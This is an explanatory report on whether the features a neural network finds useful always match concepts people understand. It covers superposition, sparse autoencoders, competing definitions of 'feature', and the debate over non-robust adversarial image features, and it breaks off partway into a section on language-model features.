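# Are the features that are useful to a neural network always concepts that people can understand?

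## What a feature is and when it counts as interpretable

In machine learning, a feature is a property of the input that a model uses to make its prediction. Engineers once chose most features by hand. For example, a program that read handwritten digits might receive the number of closed loops in each digit. A neural network instead learns its own features during training, which adjusts the network's internal settings to reduce its errors. Features form because they help reduce those errors, and the training objective contains no term for whether a person could understand what the network has learned.

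People can understand much of what a neural network computes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, have found curve detectors and dog-head detectors in image models and a direction for singular versus plural in language models. They have also found features that predict well but that nobody recognises. Whether a useful feature must match something people understand depends partly on the evidence and partly on how "feature" is defined. The literature has several incompatible definitions, and under one of them, only something people can understand counts as a feature.

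### Neurons, tokens and directions

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, often ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" on an input when its activation is high. During training, gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) observes that the best possible predictor under such a loss follows from the probabilities of the possible answers given the input, a calculation that does not involve human concepts.

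A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer reads this list and adds to it in two steps. Attention first brings in information from other tokens, and then a block of neurons called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's list separately.

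Any list of $d$ activations is also a point in a $d$-dimensional space, called the activation space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of the $d$ numbers, and a single neuron is a mixture that uses only one of them. Word vectors are the classic example. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", which suggests that gender has its own direction. Building on cases like this, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, assumes that each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$ and that, when several features are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the layer's activation is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \ldots$ The assumption holds only in part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic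 interpretability, cites features that spread over several dimensions or interact nonlinearly, and treats linear directions as a useful approximation.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is monosemantic when it responds to one consistent pattern and polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated ones. Polysemantic neurons are common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that fires on both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so anyone who labelled it "cat" would predict its behaviour badly. A neuron in a small language model fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text.

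Elhage and colleagues studied one possible cause, superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $d$. To see when superposition occurs, the researchers trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and discarded the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Each stored feature slightly interferes with the readings of its neighbours, but a ReLU can filter out small interference, and rare features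 are seldom active together.

A layer that stores features in superposition cannot give each one its own neuron, so some of its neurons will be polysemantic. But polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. Barez and colleagues point to work in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough of them for every feature, and they still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

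Bricken and colleagues give an example, without superposition, in which a neuron that responds to two features gives a lower loss than a neuron that responds to one. Suppose that a text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, each of which determines the next token, and that the model has a single neuron that can only be on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict the right token with certainty when A is present, but otherwise it has to split its probability equally among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. All four features may be familiar to people, so the example doesn't show that models learn features people can't understand. It does show that minimising prediction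 error can favour neurons that are harder to interpret, and it was part of why Bricken and colleagues gave up on building language models out of purely monosemantic neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are overlapping directions, someone has to find the directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that rebuilds the activations of the first from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. Its encoder takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a strength $f_i$ for every dictionary entry. Its decoder then adds up the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ of those entries, each multiplied by its strength, to give the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$:

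$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts the matrix $W_e$, the offsets $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$, and the directions themselves so as to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(\mathbf{x})|$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is a sparsity penalty that grows in proportion to the strength of each active entry, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A count of active entries would be a more natural penalty, but gradient descent can't minimize it because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Designers also tend to fix every $\mathbf{d}_i$ at length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without making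 anything sparser. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest entries for each input. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, and the dictionary they examined most closely has 4,096 entries.

Each dictionary entry is an SAE feature. Many SAE features are far more monosemantic than neurons, which is why the method became popular. However, the loss only rewards reconstructing activations accurately and sparsely, and neither of its terms measures meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, notes that a low SAE loss does not by itself imply interpretability, and that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together. It is also unclear whether SAEs recover parts the model really has. Bricken and colleagues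 take no position on whether models consist of features in some fundamental sense or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

### Three definitions of a feature

Elhage and colleagues concede that a satisfactory definition of "feature" is hard to find, and they consider three working ones.

The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature. This includes everything a network might compute, whether or not it is familiar to people, but it is too broad. "Cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of features, yet this definition counts all three as features.

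Another definition limits features to properties that people understand. It fits the discoveries that drew researchers to the subject, such as curves, dog heads and grammatical number, which are all easy to understand. Elhage and colleagues object with the example of AlphaFold, the system that predicts how proteins fold. If AlphaFold learned a chemical structure that improved its predictions, people might well not understand it at first, but that would be an odd reason not to call it a feature.

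Elhage and colleagues prefer a definition that doesn't depend on human judgement, in which a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they appear across vision models above a certain size. Elhage and colleagues admit that the definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, because even very large models may keep many of their features in superposition, so it is little help with a feature that nobody has yet seen in a neuron of its own.

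The choice of definition matters because if features are understandable by definition, then every useful feature is understandable, and no experiment could show otherwise. A quantity that lowers the network's error but that nobody understands would not count as a feature. This definition is in current use. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review, defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. A survey by Barez and colleagues requires understandability in one place and leaves it open in another. It applies the word "feature" to "any model representation corresponding to a human-interpretable concept", but just before this it defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that "need not admit a natural human description", and its formal definition of a feature requires only a concept in this broader sense.

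By contrast, Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, define features as the units of a network's representations that do not break down into simpler independent factors, whether or not they align with human concepts. Researchers also disagree about what kind of object a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, SAE dictionary entries and circuit components as things that researchers call features. Evidence can answer the question of whether useful features are always understandable only if the definition doesn't assume an answer. In the rest of this report, a feature is therefore a quantity that a network computes from its input, usually one that corresponds to a direction in activation space, whether or not people can understand it.

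### Human concepts and how to test for them

Freiesleben describes what concepts do rather than what they are. Having a concept makes it possible to sort things and to perform tasks. Someone who has the concept of a metro can tell fairly reliably that the systems in Munich and London are metros, and a child who has grasped addition can solve sums she has never seen. A concept is a human concept if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it.

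That standard is low enough that a notion shared by three crystallographers would meet it. Which notions meet it also changes over time. "Smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago, and people 100,000 years ago probably had hunting concepts that nobody has now. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) sets a much higher standard, which is that most humans would recognise the property. The format of an HTTP request probably isn't a concept by that standard, so a smaller share of a network's features match concepts.

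According to Freiesleben, a part of a model represents a concept if it passes two tests. The coactivation test requires the part to be active when the input contains an instance of the concept. The functional-role test requires that removing or changing the part removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. For example, a part that represented addition would be active whenever the network added, and removing it would make the network fail at sums it used to get right. Interpretability researchers run the functional-role test by removing a feature (ablation) and by raising or lowering its activation (steering).

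A unit can pass the coactivation test and do poorly on the functional-role test. Freiesleben discusses the vision network ResNet, in which up to 37 units coactivate with airplanes. When other researchers removed units of this kind from image classifiers, performance on the corresponding class fell by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. He counts this as evidence that the units do not represent the concept. One could reply that removing one of 37 airplane units is a weak test, because the others can make up for its loss. Freiesleben predicts, but has not shown, that removing all 37 would also do little damage.

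Freiesleben's coactivation test, as he words it, is too weak to establish that a feature is interpretable. The cat-and-car neuron passes as "cat face" because it is active when a cat's face appears, and its firing on cars does not count against it. Interpretability requires a stricter standard, and Bricken and colleagues set roughly the right one for their dictionaries. A description that people understand must predict when the feature fires across varied inputs, and the effect of changing the feature must fit the same description. Even good features meet this standard only to a degree. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) examines SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's large language model, and finds that they become less specific as they fire more weakly, although the researchers had picked features with straightforward interpretations. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*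 (2026) applies Freiesleben's tests to the features of language models. A check for specificity should catch the kind of failure described in its title.

It follows that monosemantic and interpretable are different properties, though the literature often runs them together. Yan and colleagues call a neuron monosemantic when it is dedicated to one concept, and since their concepts are recognisable to most people, the human match is already inside the word. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, likewise require a "single coherent concept". If monosemantic means only that a feature responds to one consistent pattern, all four combinations are possible:

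| | Matches human concepts | Matches no human concept |
|---|---|---|
| **Monosemantic** | A neuron in an image model that fires on curves | A unit that fires on one fine texture typical of sweaters, which people do not use to recognise sweaters |
| **Polysemantic** | The neuron that fires on cat faces and on car fronts | A unit that fires on the sweater texture and on an unrelated texture that people also do not use |

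The sweater texture is Freiesleben's illustration, and the unit with two textures is hypothetical. Polysemantic features, which respond to several unrelated things, are hard to classify as interpretable or not when each of those things is familiar. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and on mentions of Los Angeles. The description "Socrates or Los Angeles" would predict its firing perfectly, and anyone can understand it, but nobody has a use for the combined category. People can sometimes describe a feature by listing its triggers even when it matches no single concept.

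### Useful to the loss, to the model or to the SAE

A feature can be useful in three senses. It is useful for reducing the training loss if it lowers prediction error on the training data, which is the sense meant in this report's question. It is useful for the model's later computation if later layers use it, so that changing it changes the output. An SAE feature is useful for reconstruction if it helps the SAE rebuild activations.

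A feature can lower the network's error only by affecting its output, so any feature that helps reduce the training loss is also useful to later computation. But later layers may use a feature in ways that leave the error unchanged or even raise it. A feature that is useful for reconstruction may not help with either the training loss or later computation, because activations can vary strongly along a direction that later layers don't use, and an SAE still lowers its own loss by copying that variation.

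Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, measured the difference between reconstructing a model's activations and preserving its later computation. They compared ordinary SAEs with end-to-end SAEs on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They trained the end-to-end SAEs by feeding the SAE's output back into the model and penalising any change in the model's predictions, while keeping the sparsity penalty. In the sixth layer, an ordinary SAE used an average of 69.4 active features per input and an end-to-end SAE used 27.5, although inserting either one raised the model's loss by almost the same amount (0.145 and 0.144).

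The end-to-end SAE may have reached the right predictions through different computations from the original model's, and its activations in later layers did diverge from the original ones. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a version that also had to match the activations in all later layers. It needed 36.8 active features on average, just over half as many as an ordinary SAE, with a slightly smaller rise in loss, and its features scored at least as well on interpretability. Ordinary SAEs therefore use part of their dictionary for structure that matters little to the model's predictions.

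This limits what we can conclude from a single SAE feature. A feature that nobody can interpret may be a by-product of the SAE rather than part of the model's reasoning. The model may also make little use of a feature that everybody can interpret. Zhang and Wang argue that even a complete, sparse dictionary without duplicates supports causal claims only if later layers use its features in the context being studied.

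### Always, usually or in principle

The claim that useful features are necessarily interpretable can mean three things. The strongest version is that people can already interpret every useful feature. To refute it, one would need only a single clear example of a feature that lowers the error but whose firing and effects people cannot predict from any available description. The leading candidates are non-robust features, which predict an image's label but can be reversed by a change to the image too small for people to notice.

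A weaker claim is that useful features are usually interpretable. A few exceptions wouldn't refute it, so testing it means measuring how common they are. The result depends on whether every feature counts equally or features are weighted by their activation. Zhang and Wang studied SAEs with between 4,000 and 128,000 features and found that the ten most frequently firing features carried a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and more than 30% in some SAEs. Almost all of an SAE's features could therefore be interpretable while a few uninterpretable ones account for much of its activation.

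The most generous claim is that people could in principle understand any useful feature after enough study. The AlphaFold example is compatible with this claim, since Elhage and colleagues describe a structure that people would not understand initially. Freiesleben's definition is compatible with it too, because a human concept needs only one person who can use it and communicate about it. A feature that matches no human concept today would match one as soon as somebody learned to recognise it and could explain it to a colleague. No present failure to interpret a feature can refute this claim, because its defender can always ask for more time. An argument against it would have to show that some features are beyond human capacities altogether, perhaps because any accurate description would be too long for a person to hold in mind. Freiesleben thinks that networks probably learn both human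 and non-human concepts, and treats it as an open question whether people could in principle understand the non-human ones.

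## Image features that predict the label but that people cannot recognise

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it but a person would not. In an image, the alteration can be too small to see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that ordinary images contain patterns that predict the label but that people do not notice. Networks learn these patterns because they are predictive, and an attacker can make a tiny change to the image that reverses which label they indicate. Many researchers had instead attributed the errors to defects such as overfitting (learning quirks of the training examples that do not hold for new ones), and expected better models to be free of them. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, image classifiers have useful features that people cannot recognise.

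### Useful features and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two classes, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. A feature $f$ is any function that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled so that it averages zero and has a variance of one. The feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

The left side is the average, over all images, of the label times the feature. It is high when the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. The feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it stays useful even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change $\delta$ to every image:

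$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

$\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes, which researchers usually limit to ones that people would not notice. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \geq 0$.

Ordinary training is blind to this difference. A simple classifier multiplies each feature by a weight $w_f$, adds the results to a constant $b$ and predicts the sign of the total. The simplest loss for such a classifier is

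$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[y\Big(b + \sum_f w_f\, f(x)\Big)\Big] = -\,b\,\mathbb{E}[y] - \sum_f w_f\,\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]$$

Each feature affects the loss only through its usefulness, $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)]$, and not through the worst-case quantity. A visible tail and an invisible pattern that are equally useful therefore lower the loss equally. Ilyas and colleagues use this loss for simplicity and note that the framework extends to more practical losses. Adversarial training does account for the worst case, because it computes the loss on the most damaging permitted version of each image.

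### A faint pattern spread over many pixels

An invented example shows how a pattern people cannot see can predict the label better than anything they can see. Suppose two classes of animal differ in ear length. Measured in standard deviations, ear length averages $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, so guessing from the ears is right 84% of the time.

Suppose each image has 10,000 pixels. In images of one class, half of the pixels, always the same ones, are on average 0.02 brighter than normal, and the other half are 0.02 darker. In the other class, the pattern is reversed. Each pixel also varies at random, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 1. A guess based on a single pixel is right only 50.8% of the time. But a network can add up every pixel's difference from normal, after flipping the sign for the pixels that are darker in the first class. The total then averages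 $10{,}000 \times 0.02 = 200$ for the first class and $-200$ for the other, with a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ because the pixels vary independently. Each average is two standard deviations from zero, so a guess based on the sign of the total is right 98% of the time.

On Ilyas and colleagues' usefulness scale, the ears score 0.71 and the faint pattern scores 0.89. A classifier that combines them in the best proportion gives the faint pattern twice the weight of the ears and is right 98.7% of the time.

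An attacker can change each pixel by 0.04 against the pattern. This is a twenty-fifth of a pixel's normal variation and leaves the ears looking the same, but it turns every $+0.02$ into $-0.02$ and moves the average total from $+200$ to $-200$. The faint pattern's usefulness falls from 0.89 to $-0.89$, and the combined classifier's accuracy falls from 98.7% to about 9%. The classifier still works as trained, relying on what was the best evidence in its training data, but the attacker has reversed that evidence.

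### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such patterns. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups larger photographs into nine classes such as dogs and birds. The procedure had five steps.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the original images.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class. In one version of the experiment they chose it at random. In another they used a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one on the list, so that all birds became "cat" and all deer became "dog".
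3. They altered the image in 100 small steps until the classifier assigned it to the target class. The method, projected gradient descent, follows the slope of the loss while keeping the total change within a budget. For CIFAR-10 the budget was 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image, that is a change of about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1.
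4. They gave the altered image the target class as its label. To a person, it was now a normal picture of a bird with the label "cat".
5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these pictures and tested it on the original, unaltered test images with their correct labels.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
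| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels moved by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new classifiers were trained almost entirely on pictures whose labels people would call wrong, yet they learned to classify normal pictures correctly. What they learned must have been in the alterations and must also occur in unaltered images, where it predicts the true class.

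The fixed rule gives lower scores than random labels but stronger evidence. With random labels, the visible content of a picture doesn't predict its label, so learning to recognise that content wouldn't help the new classifier in training. With the fixed rule, visible content predicts the training label perfectly, because every picture labelled "cat" shows a bird. A classifier that learned to recognise birds by their visible features would do very well in training and then label every bird in the test set a cat. To classify test pictures correctly, the new classifier therefore had to rely on invisible features even though the visible ones favoured the wrong label.

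Ilyas and colleagues measured the outcome of this competition by scoring the CIFAR-10 classifier against both sets of labels. Its predictions matched the true label on 43.7% of test images and the moved label on 16.2%. As a control, they repeated the procedure with alterations computed on an adversarially trained classifier, whose predictions rarely change in response to such small alterations. The resulting classifier matched the true label on 5.8% of images and the moved label on 65.5%. So when the alterations carried no strong invisible evidence, the classifier learned the features that people see.

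In a companion experiment, the researchers replaced each training image but kept its label. To make each replacement, they took another image at random and altered it until an ordinary network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to the original. The replacement still looked mostly like the random image. A network trained on these replacements classified 87.7% of normal CIFAR-10 test images correctly. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, a later reply to critics, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) concluded that, to do well on standard image datasets, models may not need any information that people would find meaningful.

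### Leakage and copying

The alterations may contain faint features that people would recognise if they were stronger. For example, an attack that pushes a picture towards "cat" may make it look very slightly more like a cat. With random labels, even a trace of this would help the network, since nothing else in the visible content predicts the label.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much robust features could contribute to these results. He took ten provably robust features from a simple linear classifier and trained a new linear classifier on them alone. With random labels, it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so robust features can account for a substantial part of that result. The total for CIFAR-10 was 63.3%, so their share is larger than Goh's comparison suggests, because he uses the 88% total for Restricted ImageNet. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, since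 a deeper network might extract more. With the fixed rule, the same classifier reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Robust features hurt accuracy there, as the design of the experiment implies, and Goh accepts that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7% accuracy in that experiment.

Goh also found a gap in the definitions. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), he built a "contaminated" feature by adding a useful, robust feature to a useless, fragile one. The sum predicts the label because of its robust part, but an attacker can reverse it by changing its fragile part. It therefore counts as useful and non-robust, even though no fragile pattern in the data predicts the label. Engstrom and colleagues agree that their definition includes such features but argue that these features cannot explain the experiment. An attack on a contaminated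 feature would change only the useless part, so the new classifier would learn to associate the robust part with the wrong label. It would then fail on the test set, but the classifier in the experiment did not.

Another reply, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019), treats the result as a form of distillation, in which a new model copies an old one by training on its outputs. The new classifier's accuracy would then come from what the first one learned, passed on through the labels. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the effect also appears when the new network has a different architecture, so it can't be copying the old network's weights. They claim that it copies the old network's features instead. If the first classifier has learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs, it will label green pictures as frogs, and a network trained on those labels will learn the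 same association. The new network will be accurate on new images only if the copied features also predict the correct labels there.

### Adversarial examples that contain no useful feature

Not every adversarial example contains a hidden feature. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) found a way to make examples that contain none. He trained ten more networks on the same task and searched for alterations that fooled the target network but not the other ten. The search succeeded 99.3% of the time, but only 1.7% of the resulting examples fooled a newly trained network, compared with 82.5% of examples made by the standard method.

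He then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. A network trained on his special examples had 2.8% accuracy on the true labels and 70.8% on the moved ones, so it had learned only what people see. A network trained on standard adversarial examples scored 33.2% and 27.3%. When the attack was limited by capping the change to each pixel value instead of the total change, training on the standard examples gave 23.7% and 40.4%. Networks therefore do not always rely more on invisible features than on visible ones, but 23.7% is still far more than a classifier relying only on the visible content could score.

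Nakkiran also showed that a network can be vulnerable to small pixel changes even when the data contain no fragile pattern. He generated images that were either all black or all white, with slight noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple classifier can separate the two kinds even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. He trained a deep network until it had memorised the wrong labels, and altering the pixels by 0.01 then changed its answer on almost all test images.

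He calls the definition of a non-robust feature "vacuous", because every dataset has features that satisfy it. For any robust feature, one can construct a fragile one that gives the same values on all real images and differs only on images that never occur. This objection seems right, so the case for unrecognised features has to rest on the experiments rather than on the definition. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do.

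The share of adversarial examples that use such features depends on the strength of the attack. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether examples that fooled the original also changed the copies' predictions. They classed examples that did not as "adversarial bugs", or flaws specific to one network. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 1/255, 64.3% of successful examples had little effect on the copies (under a tenth of the difference between two normal images of the classes in question). The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

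Crawford and colleagues also replicated the relabelling experiment, with accuracies of 62.0% for random labels and 33.4% for the fixed rule. Accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8% with examples designed not to affect other networks. A new laboratory has therefore reproduced both the central result and Nakkiran's exception to it almost seven years later. The classification into bugs and features is less certain because it assumes that networks trained on the same data learn the same features, so a useful feature that only one of five networks had learned would count as a bug.

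### What the unrecognised features respond to

The relabelling experiment shows that the features exist, but not what they look like. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, consider two possibilities. The features may respond to artefacts of the dataset unrelated to the visible object, or to small parts of the object, such as a cat's whiskers, which a tiny alteration can imitate.

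Springer and colleagues trained classifiers by the relabelling method and tested them on images rebuilt to contain only the features of an adversarially trained, or robust, network. If invisible features had nothing to do with visible ones, a classifier trained on the fixed-rule version should do worse than guessing on these images. It scored between 21.8% and 24.4% on their version of Restricted ImageNet, where guessing gives 11.1%, and between 11.1% and 14.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. They conclude that robust and non-robust features are entangled, and that the non-robust ones may be easier to interpret than adversarial examples suggest.

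The CIFAR-10 margin is small, and the test depends on the rebuilt images containing no non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues found that networks trained on such images still learn non-robust features. They take this as support for entanglement, because they think robust features are themselves made up of many non-robust ones. Either way, it is hard to separate an image's recognisable features cleanly from its unrecognisable ones.

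Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether these features are useful in any deep sense. They built one set of images from the features of an ordinary classifier and another from those of an adversarially trained classifier, much as in the companion experiment above. They then trained networks on each set by ordinary training with labels and by three methods that use no labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to match altered copies of the same image; in masked image modelling, it fills in missing patches; and in diffusion, it removes noise. They then tested how well a simple linear classifier could sort images using what each network had learned.

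Li and colleagues expressed each score as a fraction of the score that the same method reached with normal images. On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored at least 0.79 under every method, while the non-robust features scored as low as 0.31. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, the non-robust features scored 0.65 under ordinary training with labels but 0.14 under diffusion. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one training method, not real features.

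This matters to anyone who wants features that capture what an object is, and it bears on the philosopher Cameron Buckner's question of whether non-robust features are artefacts or discoveries. It does not show that these features are useless for reducing the training loss, which is the question here. Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples hardly transfer between training methods, as would be expected if each method produced its own non-robust features.

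A better reason to doubt their importance is that they may add little to the visible features. Adversarial training discourages a network from using them, and in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues it lowered accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images from 95.3% to 90.8%. This drop is only a rough measure of their contribution, because adversarial training also changes other things. But it suggests that unrecognised features improve a classifier only modestly when it can also use visible ones, even though they can support a fairly good classifier alone.

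### Superposition as a rival explanation

Research on superposition offers an explanation of adversarial examples that does not require unrecognisable features. Overlapping features normally interfere with each other only slightly, but an attacker can change many of them at once so that the interference adds up. Suppose that 100 features each overlap with the direction for "cat" by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.1 adds $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$ to the reading for "cat", as much as a real cat might. The 100 features could be ordinary ones, such as grass and wheels, but the alteration would still look like noise because they have nothing in common except their overlap with "cat".

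Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks became easier to attack as they packed in more features per dimension, but hesitated to extend this to real models. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They showed that adversarial training reduces superposition in networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. They could not measure superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image classifier, but they found that sparse autoencoders reconstruct its activations better after adversarial training, and inferred that superposition had decreased.

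*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a layer holds. The study found that adversarial training reduces this number when the task is hard and the network has limited capacity, but increases it when the task is simple and the network has spare capacity. This contradicts the prediction that robust networks always have less superposition.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the more limited claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but is not the only cause. For a small linear network, they derived the most damaging alteration from the angles between the features. The alterations found by a standard attack matched it closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. They also found evidence of the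 same structure in image classifiers. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), cautions that the formula for the attack does not by itself show that superposition is the source, and that the evidence from deep networks concerns interference in the final layer rather than features recovered from earlier layers.

Stevinson and colleagues found that as the arrangement of features in different small networks became more similar, the share of attacks that transferred from one to another rose from 5% to 98%. An attack can therefore transfer because two networks overlap their features in the same way, even if neither uses a pattern that people can't recognise. So transfer, which Crawford and colleagues treat as the mark of a useful data feature, is not conclusive evidence of one.

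The relabelling experiment is harder to explain by superposition. In that experiment, the new network must learn something from the alterations that also holds for unaltered pictures. If an attack on "cat" consists of faint traces of grass and wheels, a network that learns to associate those with "cat" should be no better at recognising cats in unaltered pictures. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the attacks encode interfering combinations of useful circuits, but none of the experiments they list tests this. Until someone repeats the relabelling in a network whose features are all known and visible, non-robust features in the data remain the better explanation of the fixed-rule result.

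### Not recognised, or not understandable?

The relabelling result is strong evidence against the claim that people can recognise every useful feature of an image classifier. People see nothing of a cat in the altered bird, yet a network learns enough from such pictures to classify real cats. The evidence that people see nothing is informal, since Ilyas and colleagues show sample images instead of testing observers. A comment on the forum post *ironing out the squiggles* mentions research suggesting that such alterations can affect people too, but weak sensitivity under special conditions would not amount to recognising a cat.

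The result is weaker evidence against the claim that people can understand every useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but a brittle feature can be comprehensible. Robustness depends on how large a change reverses a feature, not on whether the feature has a simple description. For example, the faint pattern in the invented example could make every pixel 0.02 brighter in one class and 0.02 darker in the other. The feature would still predict the label 98% of the time, nobody could see it against the noise, and a change of 0.04 per pixel would reverse it. But the feature would be average brightness, which everyone understands and a light meter could measure.

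Some real non-robust features may be of this kind. Goh made pictures of the linear features he studied, so people could at least inspect them. In a reply that Engstrom and colleagues discuss, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer trained models on only the high-frequency part of images, the fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next. People cannot classify objects from this detail, but they can describe what kind of information it is. If Springer and colleagues are right, a feature that looks like noise in an adversarial example may respond to whiskers in a photograph.

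In the original version of the example, half of the pixels are brighter and half are darker. If the bright positions follow no rule, the shortest accurate description is a list of 10,000 signs. A person could read the list and check it with a computer but could not use it to judge a picture. The relabelling experiment doesn't show which kind of feature is more common, because it measures the combined effect of all the invisible features and does not isolate any of them. Researchers therefore can't take a single feature from it to check against the available descriptions, so the experiment provides no clear counterexample to the claim that people can already interpret every useful feature.

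## Language-model features that follow token correlations instead of concepts

Researchers can use SAEs to inspect a language model's features one at a time, which the relabelling experiment did not allow. Some of these features follow statistical regularities among tokens that people have no ready concept for. Others look strange only because of how an SAE divides up the model's activations.

### What next-token training rewards

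A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its training loss, the cross-entropy, is the average of $-\log_2 p$, measured in bits, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next.

Take a feature $F$ that either fires ($F=1$) or does not ($F=0$), and let $Y$ be the next token. If the model makes the best predictions it can from $F$ alone, its average loss is

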